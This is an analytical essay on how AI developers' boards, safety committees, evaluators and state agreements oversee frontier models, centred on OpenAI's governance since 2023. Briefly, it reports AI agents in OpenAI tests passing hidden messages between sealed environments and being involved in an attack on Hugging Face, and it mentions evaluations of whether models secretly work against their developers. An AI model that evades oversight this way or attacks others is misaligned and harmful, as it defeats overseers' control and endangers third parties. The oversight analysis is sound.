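A stake like this gives the government a reason to want the company to do well. Before the government invested in Intel, Trump called for the company's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign, but he has since boasted that the stake, which cost $8.9 billion, is worth over $60 billion, according to Engadget. A 5% stake in OpenAI would be worth a little under $40 billion at the value implied by the OpenAI Foundation's holding. An administration that delayed one of OpenAI's models would reduce the value of its own shares.

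The golden share in US Steel is a better model for safety. The government demanded it in June 2025 as a condition of letting Japan's Nippon Steel buy the company. It gives the President the right to appoint one director and a veto over decisions such as moving the headquarters or sending production abroad. That September, US Steel reversed a plan to stop processing steel slabs at its plant in Granite City, Illinois. The Wall Street Journal reported that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had threatened to use the veto.

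A shareholder can normally vote in its own interest unless it controls the company, so a veto share largely avoids the divided loyalty of an appointed director. The government could hold a share in an AI developer that let it veto the release of models above a set level of danger. But the holder would need to know about the danger in time, and the share would provide that information only if its terms required the company to disclose it. The Granite City case also shows that a president may use a veto to protect jobs in a particular town, and the holder of a safety veto could similarly use it to influence what a chatbot says about the government.

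### Political control and shared blame

The strongest evidence for that worry comes from Fannie Mae, which the Federal Housing Finance Agency took control of in 2008. Fannie Mae's *Corporate Governance* page states that its directors now owe their duties solely to the agency. That removes the problem of divided loyalty, but it also means no director has a duty to disagree with the agency. The agency is still the company's regulator, and Layton (2021) notes that it has all the authority that would normally belong to shareholders, directors and managers.

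In March 2025 Bill Pulte, newly confirmed as director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency, made himself chairman of both Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Fannie's board removed eight members and appointed four, including him (ABA Banking Journal's *FHFA director named chair of Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac*, 2025). If either company now makes a disastrous decision, the official responsible for investigating it will have chaired the board that made it. An AI regulator that appointed a director to OpenAI's board would face a milder version of this problem if that director approved a harmful release.

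Sanders's bill would partly protect commissioners from presidential control by giving them five-year terms and allowing the President to remove them only for inefficiency, neglect or malfeasance. The Trump administration has argued before the Supreme Court that such limits on removal are unconstitutional. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* also warns that even if government appointees were a minority on a board, other directors might change their votes for fear of government retaliation.

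A permanent government majority on a developer's board could also raise a constitutional question. Amtrak, the national passenger railway, refused to display a political billboard by the artist Michael Lebron. In *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (1995), the Supreme Court ruled that the First Amendment's free speech protections bound Amtrak as they bind the government, because Congress had created it by special law for public purposes and the government had permanent authority to appoint most of its directors. OpenAI and Anthropic were founded privately, so the ruling would not apply to them directly. But the closer a developer came to Amtrak's position, the easier it would be to challenge a chatbot's refusal to discuss a political subject as government censorship.

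The American Action Forum's other objection is that one government body would have directors at every rival developer. US antitrust law generally forbids a person to serve as a director of two large competitors, because that person could help the companies avoid competing with each other. To address this, the bill forbids the commission to use its votes in ways that coordinate the companies' competitive conduct. The think tank doubts that anyone could enforce this when all the directors have the same goals. If enforced, the rule might also stop the commission from getting every developer to hold back the same dangerous capability at once, which no single company's board can do.

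## The case that membership matters less than power

All four demands assume that directors who recognise a danger can do something about it. Those who doubt this include former members of OpenAI's board. In November 2026 Helen Toner told Decoder, a podcast from the technology site The Verge, that she would of course vote to dismiss Altman again, and that the directors had known it would be painful. She added that people are in a bad position if their hopes for the future depend on one person being trustworthy, according to Infobae's *Exdirectora de OpenAI advirtió que las empresas de IA usan esta tecnología* (2026). She wants different structures, with more people and more perspectives. A better board might provide part of that, but she and Tasha McCauley had already called for legislation in The Economist in May 2024, while standing by the dismissal, as the technology site BGR reported.

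### Staff and investors who can leave

A board that dismisses a chief executive cannot make employees work for the successor. If the 700 or so OpenAI employees who signed the November 2023 letter had left, they could have continued their research at Microsoft, where OpenAI's nonprofit had no authority. The directors would have controlled a company with about a tenth of its staff. Even a director who cared only about safety had a reason to give in, because refusing could have moved the work beyond the board's control.

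Mira Murati, whom the board first chose as interim chief executive, still defends Altman's return on similar grounds. She said in June 2026 that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart without him, according to a Chinese report, 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026). The report also describes a deposition in which Toner said Murati had waited to see which side would prevail without realising that she would decide the outcome. Murati had told the board about problems with Altman's management, and was then the first to sign the letter asking for his return, according to 中国企业家杂志's *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), a magazine article based on Karen Hao's book about OpenAI.

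The directors had made their position worse by explaining so little. McCauley testified in May 2026 that the directors had heard reports of Altman and Greg Brockman phoning employees to say "There's been an evil coup", according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). If those reports were right, staff were hearing one side of the story from leaders they knew and almost nothing from the board.

The directors could have told staff more. Toner testified that they had acted on "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight (Fortune, 2026). Murati said under oath that Altman had wrongly told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board (Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff*). Staff who read an example like that on the day of the dismissal might have hesitated before signing.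 OpenAI's later board has denied the accusations that Toner and McCauley made in The Economist (The Decoder, *OpenAI board refutes allegations against CEO Sam Altman by former board members*).

In a May 2024 interview transcribed by Podchaser, Toner said the directors kept their plans secret because they expected Altman to do everything he could to undermine them if he found out. After she left the board, she followed advice to stay quiet while the internal investigation continued. But the secrecy also stopped the directors from winning over senior staff and Microsoft beforehand, or finding a successor who supported the decision. A fuller explanation might not have been enough, since Ilya Sutskever knew the board's reasons better than almost anyone and still signed the letter.

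The directors of the chipmaker Nvidia also took back a chief executive in November 2026. They had accepted Jensen Huang's resignation on 11 November, after press reports about his personal relationships. An open letter asking for his return drew more than 200,000 signatures, about 10,000 of them from employees, according to its organisers. On 17 November the interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said on television that the board would not reinstate him. The board reinstated him five days later, according to Observer's *Why Nvidia’s Board Reversed Course and Brought Jensen Huang Back as CEO* (2026), and the share price rose by about a third the next morning. Governance experts said the reversal undermined the board's credibility, according to CBS News' *Huang's return as Nvidia CEO raises questions about its board, experts said* (2026).

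The dispute at Nvidia was not about AI safety. President Trump also claimed some credit for the result, so it is hard to tell how much the staff and investors mattered. Nvidia's directors fared better than OpenAI's because the board was not cleared out. Nvidia announced that independent directors would continue investigating a foreign intelligence effort against Huang, that the board had set up a committee on national security and export controls, and that the company would hire a chief compliance officer. Directors who give way over a chief executive can therefore still impose new checks on him.

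Boards sometimes remove a prominent chief executive for good, as Intel's did when it forced out Pat Gelsinger in December 2024. OpenAI's board was unusual because employees, investors and its largest commercial partner all opposed it at the same time.

The SSC could come under the same pressure if it blocked an important release. In the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *OpenAI: The nonprofit refuses to die*, host Rob Wiblin said that members might need "a lot of intestinal fortitude" to use their authority. His guest Tyler Whitmer, a litigator who helped write Not For Private Gain's response to the restructuring, thought much would depend on the people. This is a reason to care about membership, because a charter can't give members courage or the trust of the research staff.

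### Founders who hold the votes

When a founder controls a company's votes, its directors are more like advisers, who can warn the founder or resign. The Wall Street Journal reported that Kenneth Chenault, a former chief executive of American Express, left Facebook's board in 2020 after disagreements with Mark Zuckerberg over governance and political content. His departure did not change Zuckerberg's voting power. An expert on AI safety would be in the same position on the board of Meta, Alphabet or SpaceX.

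However, a founder who controls the votes still depends on others for money. Travis Kalanick and his allies controlled most of the votes at Uber when five large investors demanded his resignation in June 2017, and he resigned. Adam Neumann held a majority at the office-rental company WeWork, but he stepped down in 2019 after investors turned against its planned share sale and it began to run short of cash. The power to withdraw support, which defeated OpenAI's board, also defeated both founders.

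AI developers that need outside money for data centres could face similar pressure from investors. It would have less effect on Alphabet and Meta, which make large profits from advertising. Investors also normally use such pressure to protect their money. Uber's investors acted after a run of scandals that threatened the business, and there is little reason to expect investors to act over a danger that would fall mainly on outsiders.

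### Choosing people who fit in

Directors usually choose new colleagues they expect to get on with, and a successful chief executive can influence the choice without breaking any rule. *Endogenously Chosen Boards of Directors and Their Monitoring of the CEO* (Hermalin and Weisbach, 1998) models the choice as a negotiation between the chief executive and the directors. If the company has done well, the chief executive is hard to replace and can hold out for directors who will monitor him less closely. Boards therefore tend to become less independent the longer a successful chief executive stays. Altman became very hard to replace at OpenAI after 700 employees threatened to follow him out of the company.

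Toner's own experience suggests what can happen to a director who does not fit in. In October 2023 she co-wrote *Decoding Intentions*, which compared OpenAI's approach to releasing models unfavourably with Anthropic's. According to the New York Times, Altman complained to her that the paper was damaging to the company. Toner said in 2024 that he had then misled other directors to try to push her off the board.

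But Altman could not choose his own board when he returned, and had to bargain even though nearly all the staff supported him. Adam D'Angelo, who had voted to dismiss him, kept his seat, and Altman stayed off the board for almost four months while a law firm investigated him.

The effect on later appointments is harder to judge. Whitmer said in November 2025 that he would watch whether the next director to sit only on the Foundation's board was a real AI safety expert or a "shill". Paul Christiano, who got the seat, clearly has the expertise. But the directors could have passed over equally qualified people who had publicly opposed OpenAI's releases, and outsiders would not be able to tell. Such selection is likely to matter less at Anthropic, where the trustees who elect four of the seven directors do not work for the company.

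### Names that reassure

Outsiders can see who sits on a board but not what the board does, so appointing a respected person can reassure customers, investors and officials even if nothing else changes. If that person has criticised the company, joining the board may also make them less outspoken.

The blood-testing company Theranos shows that a prominent board may not restrain a founder who controls the votes. Its directors included the former secretaries of state George Shultz and Henry Kissinger, but its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, held nearly all the votes. Shultz's grandson Tyler, who worked there, told him that the company's tests were unreliable, but Shultz believed Holmes. In 2022 a jury convicted her of defrauding investors. Few of the directors knew anything about laboratory testing, so campaigners for expert directors can also cite the case.

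OpenAI's board had a similar effect before the dismissal. In June 2023 Altman told a Bloomberg conference that nobody should trust any one person with this technology, and that the board's ability to fire him was important. McCauley testified that doubts were growing at the time about whether the nonprofit's directors were exercising meaningful oversight of the for-profit company, according to The Mendocino Voice. People who took comfort from the board's power to dismiss Altman did not know about these doubts.

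A well-known expert also risks her reputation if she stays on a board that ignores her, because other researchers will eventually hold her responsible for its decisions. This gives her a reason to object or leave, but it only protects the public if she is willing to leave openly.

### What directors can do that outsiders cannot

Sceptics usually prefer external auditors, evaluators who work inside the company, or legislation. Each can do something that a director cannot, but a director has some powers that all of them lack.

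A director of a Delaware company may inspect any of its records for a purpose reasonably related to her role, and a court can enforce that right. This helps only if she knows what to ask for. Toner testified that OpenAI's directors were routinely not told about major developments, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026). Their legal right to the records did not prevent this. A director can also have her objections recorded in the minutes, which judges may read years later. In the Boeing case, the judge relied partly on minutes that showed no regular discussion of aircraft safety.

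If a director resigns, the public may learn that something is wrong. A company listed in the United States must report a director's departure within four business days. If she left over a disagreement about the company's operations, policies or practices, the company must describe the disagreement and publish any letter she wrote about it. This rule now covers Anthropic but not OpenAI, whose shares are unlisted. *Do Independent Director Departures Predict Future Bad Events?* (Fahlenbrach, Low and Stulz, 2017) found that companies were more likely to correct their accounts and face fraud lawsuits after independent directors left unexpectedly. But if a director says she is leaving to spend more time on other work, the company doesn't have to explain her departure, and she loses her vote when she leaves.

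Embedded evaluators are outside researchers who work inside a company for a time and then report on it. In September 2026 Altman promised to give them the same access as employees. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of evaluators but argued that the terms fall well short of the promise:

- Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, to test whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. OpenAI may redact confidential information from its reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.
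- Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a narrower project than the one it had proposed.
- Transluce has six weeks to review alignment tests, and cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
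- Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers.

Mowshowitz points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. They also can't read OpenAI employees' Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a repost of an NPR report. Tomek Korbak, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in the autumn, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise". OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

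| | Director | Embedded evaluator at OpenAI | State attorney general |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to records | Anything relevant to her role, if she knows to ask | What the agreement lists | What a subpoena or agreement covers |
| Time | Part-time, often for years | Weeks or months of dedicated work | Mostly during an investigation |
| Power over a release | A vote | None | Can ask a court to intervene |
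| Publishing findings | Rarely, because of confidentiality | Yes, within limits that OpenAI has agreed | Yes, in court filings |
| Who can end the role | Whoever elects or removes directors | OpenAI, by not renewing the agreement | Voters, or whoever appoints the attorney general |

Evaluators are better placed than part-time directors to find a fault in a model and tell the public about it. But they cannot delay the model's release, and they depend on the company for their next agreement. Directors could reduce that dependence by choosing the evaluators themselves and receiving their reports directly, as an audit committee does with its auditor.

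The White House accord of September 2026 divides the work in a similar way. It calls for outside auditors or evaluators to assess a developer's safety controls and for an independent board committee to oversee their findings. But according to Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, it does not define who may carry out an assessment or what counts as independence. Desai's company sells such assessments, so she has an interest in stricter rules about who can do them. Her objection is still fair, because a developer could choose a lenient auditor and a narrow scope, which would leave the committee little to act on.

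Laws are much harder to escape by changing employers. If OpenAI's staff had moved to Microsoft in 2023, a statute covering both companies would still have applied to them. Huang's return did not affect the subpoena that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had served on Nvidia over possible transfers of chips and confidential information to China. Bonta's office said the questions remained open, according to Observer.

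Legal action usually comes late, though. Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that it had failed to contain the experimental systems involved in the attack on the AI company Hugging Face, according to TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe*. OpenAI disputes the allegations. The attack happened four months before the lawsuit, and in May OpenAI staff had noticed agents passing messages between sealed test environments. A director who knew of this could have asked for the tests to stop until someone explained the messages.

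## What the agreements of 2025 and 2026 require of boards

Directors have a stronger position against management if their powers are in writing and somebody outside the company can enforce them. OpenAI is the only leading AI developer whose safety committee is covered by an agreement with state officials, because it began as a charity and state attorneys general supervise charities. Delaware's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

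Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, began reviewing OpenAI's restructuring in October 2024, when the company planned to end its nonprofit's oversight of the business. OpenAI dropped that plan under pressure from her and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. In October 2025 both agreed not to object to a revised plan, and Not For Private Gain counted 20 concessions they had obtained in return. The attorneys general had no comparable leverage over Google, Meta or Anthropic, none of which is a charity.

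The concessions address some of the demands about boards but not others. They do not require any director to have technical expertise, and they give no board seat to the government or the public. Instead, members of the nonprofit's Mission & Strategy Committee must be available to meet with Bonta's office twice a year, and senior managers of the PBC must be available every quarter.

### The safety committee's formal powers

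Both states require the SSC to remain a committee of the nonprofit. This keeps it under directors who serve the mission, but gives it no automatic authority over the PBC, which is a separate corporation with its own board. OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) therefore requires the two organisations to sign a contract that gives the SSC "an effective approval right" over the PBC's actions on safety and security. Bonta's office receives a copy of the contract, but OpenAI has not published it.

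An approval right could require the PBC to get the committee's consent before it acts, or it could let the PBC act unless the committee objects. The difference matters most when part-time directors are busy or have not received the evidence, because their silence would stop a release under the first arrangement and allow it under the second.

The agreement also requires the right to be "consistent with current practice" before the restructuring. In a February 2025 statement, OpenAI (2025) described that practice as oversight of major releases, with authority to delay one until the company had resolved safety concerns. This authority is closer to a power to object than to a requirement for consent. OpenAI could therefore have written a contract that satisfies the agreement but lets a release go ahead if the committee does nothing.

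Another clause confirms that the SSC can require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems". The committee can do this even when a model falls within the company's own risk thresholds.

The committee's power over training and testing is less clear. The committee oversees model development as well as release, but the most severe measure listed in the clause is halting a release. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were running on experimental models in a test, so a halt to releases would not have stopped them. The committee could argue that suspending a dangerous test is also a safety measure, or that its approval right covers the decision to run one. OpenAI's managers could reply that halting a release is the most the agreement allows. The unpublished contract may settle the question.

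The Foundation's board can also change the committee's authority. It must notify Bonta's office before a material change, but it does not need his permission. He could still go to court if he thought the change breached the directors' duty to the nonprofit's mission.

The rules OpenAI's staff work from may not mention these powers. In September 2026 Not For Private Gain pointed out that the company had not updated its Preparedness Framework since April 2025. The framework still described the corporate structure from before the restructuring and omitted the SSC's power to halt a release. OpenAI had promised an update the previous month.

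### Who must sit where

The SSC's chair, initially Zico Kolter, must be a director of the nonprofit but not of the PBC. Only the chair has a right to receive the information given to the PBC's directors and to observe every meeting of their board and its committees. Paul Christiano is also an observer on the PBC's board, but OpenAI chose to make him one and could end the arrangement without breaching this clause.

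The agreement doesn't set the size of the committee or, apart from the rule about the chair, keep managers off it. Sam Altman is a director of the Foundation, so his fellow directors could put him back on the SSC as an ordinary member. That would reverse a change OpenAI made in 2024 and cause an outcry, but his absence is still the company's choice.

The rules for the PBC's committees are stricter. The PBC must have an audit and risk committee, a pay committee, and a nominations and governance committee, all made up entirely of independent directors. Altman cannot join any of them. The agreement therefore excludes the chief executive more firmly from decisions about executive pay than from decisions about dangerous models.

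A majority of the PBC's directors must also be independent, but the PBC's board decides who qualifies. Only the Foundation can appoint directors, which limits the influence of the board's nominations committee.

The Foundation controls appointments to the PBC's board only while it holds special Class N shares, and its own board decides whether to give them up. California's agreement requires 21 days' notice before the Foundation consents to a charter amendment that would remove its sole right to appoint the PBC's directors. That would give Bonta time to ask a judge to intervene, but the Foundation's board would decide first, and nine of its eleven members are also directors of the PBC.

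### Whether Paul Christiano's appointment met the deadline

OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025 and had a year to find a second director who would sit on the Foundation's board but not the PBC's. The Foundation announced Christiano's appointment on 9 September 2026, seven weeks before the deadline.

The two states describe the requirement differently. Delaware's announcement calls for at least two nonprofit directors, including the SSC's chair, who do not serve on the PBC's board. California's agreement requires "at least one current NFP director", in addition to the SSC's chair, to serve only on the nonprofit's board.

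Delaware's version requires only a certain number of nonprofit-only directors, and OpenAI met it with two, Kolter and Christiano. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that Christiano was joining both boards, which would have left Kolter as the only nonprofit-only director. But the OpenAI Foundation announced that Christiano would be a non-voting observer at the PBC, and Christiano wrote that he was joining the nonprofit's board. His observer role should not disqualify him, since both states treat Kolter as a nonprofit-only director even though he observes the same meetings.

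Whether OpenAI met California's version of the requirement depends on the word "current". If it means a director in office when the parties signed the agreement in October 2025, Christiano does not count, because he joined almost a year later. On that reading, OpenAI missed the deadline, because one of the directors in office then would have had to leave the PBC's board while staying on the Foundation's, and none has.

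The text gives this strict reading some support. The agreement also refers to the nonprofit's mission "as currently codified", which plainly means at the time of signing. And judges usually try to give every word of an agreement some effect, but "current" would add nothing if it only meant that the person must be a serving director on the day of the count, because everyone on the board is a serving director.

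The strict reading would also have reduced the number of directors with loyalties to both boards. Eight directors sat on both at the restructuring. Larry Summers has since left, David Vélez and Robin Vince have joined, and nine directors now sit on both. Their share of the Foundation's board has fallen only from eight of nine seats to nine of eleven.

The looser reading has more support. The clause exists to give the Foundation a second director without a duty to the PBC, and a newcomer serves that purpose at least as well as a director who has just left the company's board. Allowing a year also makes more sense for recruiting someone than for a single resignation. Delaware, which negotiated alongside California, would accept a newcomer. In November 2025, Not For Private Gain, one of OpenAI's most persistent critics, described the requirement as a second director who is not on the PBC's board,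 and asked OpenAI to appoint a new person with relevant expertise.

A judge would probably accept Christiano's appointment for these reasons. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a review by campaigners of the agreement's first year, also concluded that he met the requirement, but that OpenAI had done the bare minimum.

No official appears to have ruled on the question. The Foundation said the appointment built on the governance structure from the restructuring, including its commitments to the attorneys general, but did not claim to have met the clause. Neither Bonta nor Jennings seems to have commented publicly on whether the Foundation had met it.

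Bonta sued the Foundation and the PBC on 16 November, 19 days after the deadline, but his suit concerned the testing of dangerous models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. His office alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without*, 2026). A dispute about the 2025 agreement would go to the same court, the Superior Court in San Francisco. Bonta may accept that Christiano's appointment complies, or he may have decided that one word was not worth disputing when he had much larger complaints.

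The agreement sets no fine or automatic penalty for a breach. Both attorneys general conditioned their decision not to object on OpenAI's commitments and reserved the right to go to court, according to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era*. If OpenAI had missed the deadline, a judge would more likely have ordered it to appoint someone than undone a restructuring that investors had relied on for a year.

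### The White House accord and its board committee

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord of September 2026. It covers more companies than the restructuring agreements but is less binding, because it is voluntary and courts cannot enforce it.

The accord's first layer of oversight is each company's internal safety controls. The outside auditors are above those controls, and the independent board committee is above the auditors. President Trump also said he would name someone to oversee the accord, according to the Associated Press.

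The accord does not define independence or an acceptable assessor, as Desai objected. A company could therefore hold its committee to the stock exchanges' independence standard, which a partner at a large investor can meet, instead of a stricter one such as the ban on Anthropic's trustees holding equity.

Meta's 2019 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was more specific. The FTC, which enforces US consumer protection law, fined the company, then called Facebook, $5 billion over its handling of users' data and required an independent privacy committee on its board. An independent nominating committee had to choose the members, and only a supermajority could remove them, which limited Zuckerberg's usual control. An outside assessor, whom the FTC could approve or remove, reported to the committee. Zuckerberg had to certify compliance personally and risked penalties if he did so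 falsely.

These terms did not guarantee good results. In 2023 the FTC accused Meta of failing to comply fully, citing gaps that the assessor had found in its privacy programme. Meta disputed this. The FTC could act on the assessor's findings because it had a binding order, whereas a company that ignored its auditor under the White House accord would face only bad publicity.

None of the six signatories appears to have announced which committee will do the work the accord describes. The table lists the existing committee that comes closest at each company.

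| Signatory | Closest existing committee | Possible difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety and Security Committee | It belongs to the Foundation's board, and only its chair must stay off the PBC's |
| Anthropic | Safety and risk committee (Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell) | It has two members, and the ban on trustees holding equity does not cover them |
| Google (Alphabet) | Audit and compliance committee | It also oversees the accounts, and two founders hold most of the votes |
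| Meta | Audit and risk oversight committee | It also oversees the accounts, and Zuckerberg's votes decide who is a director |
| Nvidia | Committee on national security and export controls | The board created it for other risks |
| xAI (part of SpaceX) | None publicly identified | Elon Musk holds a majority of SpaceX's votes |

OpenAI and Anthropic could adapt committees that already deal with AI safety. Alphabet and Meta would have to create a new committee or assign this demanding technical subject to directors who already check the accounts of very large companies. In 2024 some Alphabet shareholders proposed writing AI oversight into the charter of the company's audit and compliance committee. The board opposed the proposal, and it failed.

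OpenAI's SSC sits in the parent organisation, so it does not qualify if the accord's committee must belong to the company that the auditors assess. If OpenAI created another committee at the PBC, two groups of directors would review the same models, and managers might prefer to deal with the more sympathetic one. It would be better for the SSC to receive the auditors' reports, since it already has the power to halt a release.

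### State laws

No state law in force or signed appears to regulate who sits on an AI developer's board. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and to describe the internal governance that makes staff follow it. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties, and both laws leave the choice of directors to the company.

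SB 53 requires large developers to give employees an anonymous way to report serious dangers, and to share the reports and the company's responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter. The company does not have to share a report with a director whom the employee accuses of wrongdoing. Under OpenAI's 2025 agreement, Kolter is entitled to any safety information that the PBC's directors receive, so safety reports that go to them under SB 53 must also go to him.

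A company could also make its commitments about directors enforceable by writing them into its SB 53 framework, since California can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation. But the penalties give companies a reason to promise little. Not For Private Gain reports that OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to comply with SB 53, and that the new framework is narrower than the Preparedness Framework and mostly covers models released outside the company.

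California passed laws in 2018 and 2020 that required listed companies based in the state to appoint women and people from underrepresented groups as directors. State judges struck both down in 2022 for violating the constitutional guarantee of equal treatment. Requiring a safety expert would not raise that problem, but companies could object that the state where they incorporated governs their internal affairs. OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated in Delaware, so that state would be on firmer legal ground than California in imposing such a rule.

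### What outsiders can check

In September 2026, Not For Private Gain reviewed 20 of OpenAI's commitments under the restructuring agreements. It rated the company compliant with five. It presumed compliance with eight others because it had no public evidence of a breach, though it often could not confirm that OpenAI had complied. It had doubts or concerns about five more, and the deadlines for the last two had not yet passed.

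The demands about boards vary in the same way. Some can be checked with a list of names and a little research, while others depend on documents that companies keep private.

| Demand | What names and public careers show | What only internal records show |
|---|---|---|
| Technical safety expertise | Directors' training, jobs and publications | Whether the experts see full test results |
| Directors who sit only on the nonprofit's board | Who sits on each board | Nothing more, for a simple count |
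| Independence | Jobs, companies they run, some investments | Payments, private holdings, recusals and the board's reasons |
| Exclusion of the chief executive | Whether he is a member of the committee | Whether he attends, and how much he influences the choice of members |
| Public-interest or government seats | Who appointed each director | What the director may tell the body that appointed her |
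| Power to stop a release | Almost nothing | The committee's written authority, its contract and its minutes |

Not For Private Gain found no public confirmation that the three required committees of OpenAI's PBC existed or who sat on them. Anthropic has to name its independent directors and the members of its main committees because its shares are now listed. OpenAI will have to do the same if it lists its shares, so a listing may reveal more about directors' conflicts than the restructuring agreements have. The PBC must publish a yearly report on its progress towards its mission, but the agreement does not require that report to cover directors' independence or the SSC's decisions.

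OpenAI met the requirement for directors who sit only on the nonprofit's board with a single announcement, and anyone could check this by comparing the two boards. OpenAI must also give the Foundation the staff it reasonably needs. This might matter more to the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), but outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI has done it. Campaigners who focus on names may therefore win appointments without learning whether the directors can do their job.

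The attorneys general can see more than the public, though perhaps not enough. Bonta's complaint alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas about its safety incidents with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI disputes the lawsuit's allegations. Because Bonta has sued the Foundation as well as the PBC, his lawyers can now ask a judge to order the release of the SSC's minutes and its contract with the company.

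## OpenAI's board appointments since 2023 and how they were received

Adam D'Angelo is the only one of OpenAI's six directors in November 2023 who has served continuously since then. Twelve people have joined or rejoined the board since it dismissed Sam Altman that month, and two of them have left. Two of the twelve are AI safety researchers, appointed 25 months apart.

### Three directors chosen in a crisis

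The board that took Altman back consisted of D'Angelo, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers. D'Angelo studied at the California Institute of Technology and was Facebook's chief technology officer from 2006 to 2008, according to Tech.co's *New OpenAI Board Confirmed by Sam Altman with One Big Surprise*. Taylor later held the same job, and he chaired Twitter's board when it sold the company to Musk. Both men understood software, but neither had worked on AI safety.

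OpenAI named the three in a short post that gave no reasons for choosing them. A week later Altman wrote that they would build a larger board with diverse perspectives, improve the company's governance and oversee the investigation into his dismissal. Fortune (2025) attributes Summers's nomination to his deep ties to Wall Street and Washington.

Summers also drew the harshest criticism. Jeff Hauser of the Revolving Door Project, a Washington group that scrutinises public officials' corporate ties, said the choice showed that OpenAI was "unserious about the interests of humanity". His complaints were mostly about Summers's record as an economist, including his promotion of cryptocurrency, and had little to do with AI. But Hauser also thought it naive to treat Summers as an impartial expert, and it is fair to question the impartiality of anyone who is supposed to weigh a company's interests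 against everyone else's.

That December two Democratic members of Congress, Emanuel Cleaver and Barbara Lee, urged OpenAI to diversify its all-white, all-male board. They linked the industry's lack of diversity to bias in its products. Their letter did not ask for safety specialists.

### The additions of 2024

In March 2024 OpenAI added three women to its board: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a cancer doctor who had run the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, a lawyer and former president of Sony Entertainment; and Fidji Simo, who ran the grocery delivery company Instacart. Taylor said their experience would help the board oversee OpenAI's growth and keep the company to its mission.

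None of the three had worked on AI safety. Desmond-Hellmann probably came closest to having relevant experience, because she had led product development at the biotechnology company Genentech. Drug companies must show a regulator evidence of safety before they can sell a drug, and the regulator can refuse. AI developers in the United States face no comparable test, so a director who has worked under such a requirement may have useful habits even if she cannot interpret a model evaluation.

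Altman rejoined the board on the same day. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley responded that they hoped the new board would hold OpenAI to its mission, and that they had told the investigators that deception and resistance to oversight should be unacceptable. In The Economist that May, they listed his return to the board and the departure of senior safety staff among the bad signs for OpenAI's attempt to govern itself. They had voted to remove him and so had a reputation to defend, but that has no bearing on the argument against a chief executive reviewing himself.

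Paul Nakasone joined in June. Until earlier that year, he had led both US Cyber Command and the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications. OpenAI said he would help it protect its systems from increasingly sophisticated attackers and understand how AI could strengthen cybersecurity. He joined the safety committee immediately.

Reactions to Nakasone's appointment were divided. Mark Warner, the Democrat who then chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, praised the choice. Edward Snowden, the former contractor who exposed the NSA's mass surveillance in 2013, told people never to trust OpenAI or its products. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, suggested that the appointment made sense if the main use of AI was going to be mass surveillance. Both critics were worried about what OpenAI might do with its users' data, whereas Warner was thinking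 about foreign spies. Nakasone's career prepared him well to help prevent the theft of model weights, but it does not reassure people who fear government access to private conversations.

Zico Kolter, who now heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon, joined the board in August, nine months after it was reconstituted. He was the first AI safety specialist to join after Altman's dismissal. Taylor said that Kolter's technical understanding of safety and robustness would help OpenAI ensure that its technology benefited humanity. Nathan Calvin of Encode later approved of Kolter's background but reserved judgement on the committee he chairs. Altman had left that committee the month after Kolter joined the board.

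### Infrastructure, banking and two departures

The next three directors came from finance. Adebayo Ogunlesi joined in January 2025. He founded Global Infrastructure Partners, which buys and runs airports, ports and energy companies and now belongs to the asset manager BlackRock. OpenAI pointed to his experience with infrastructure and corporate finance. It needed both for the plan it announced with several partners a week later, to spend up to $500 billion on data centres.

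Simo left the board in 2025 after agreeing to run OpenAI's applications business. She had supervised Altman as a director and would now report to him. Nothing suggests that she had been lenient with him, but a board loses some credibility when one of its outside members takes a senior job with the company.

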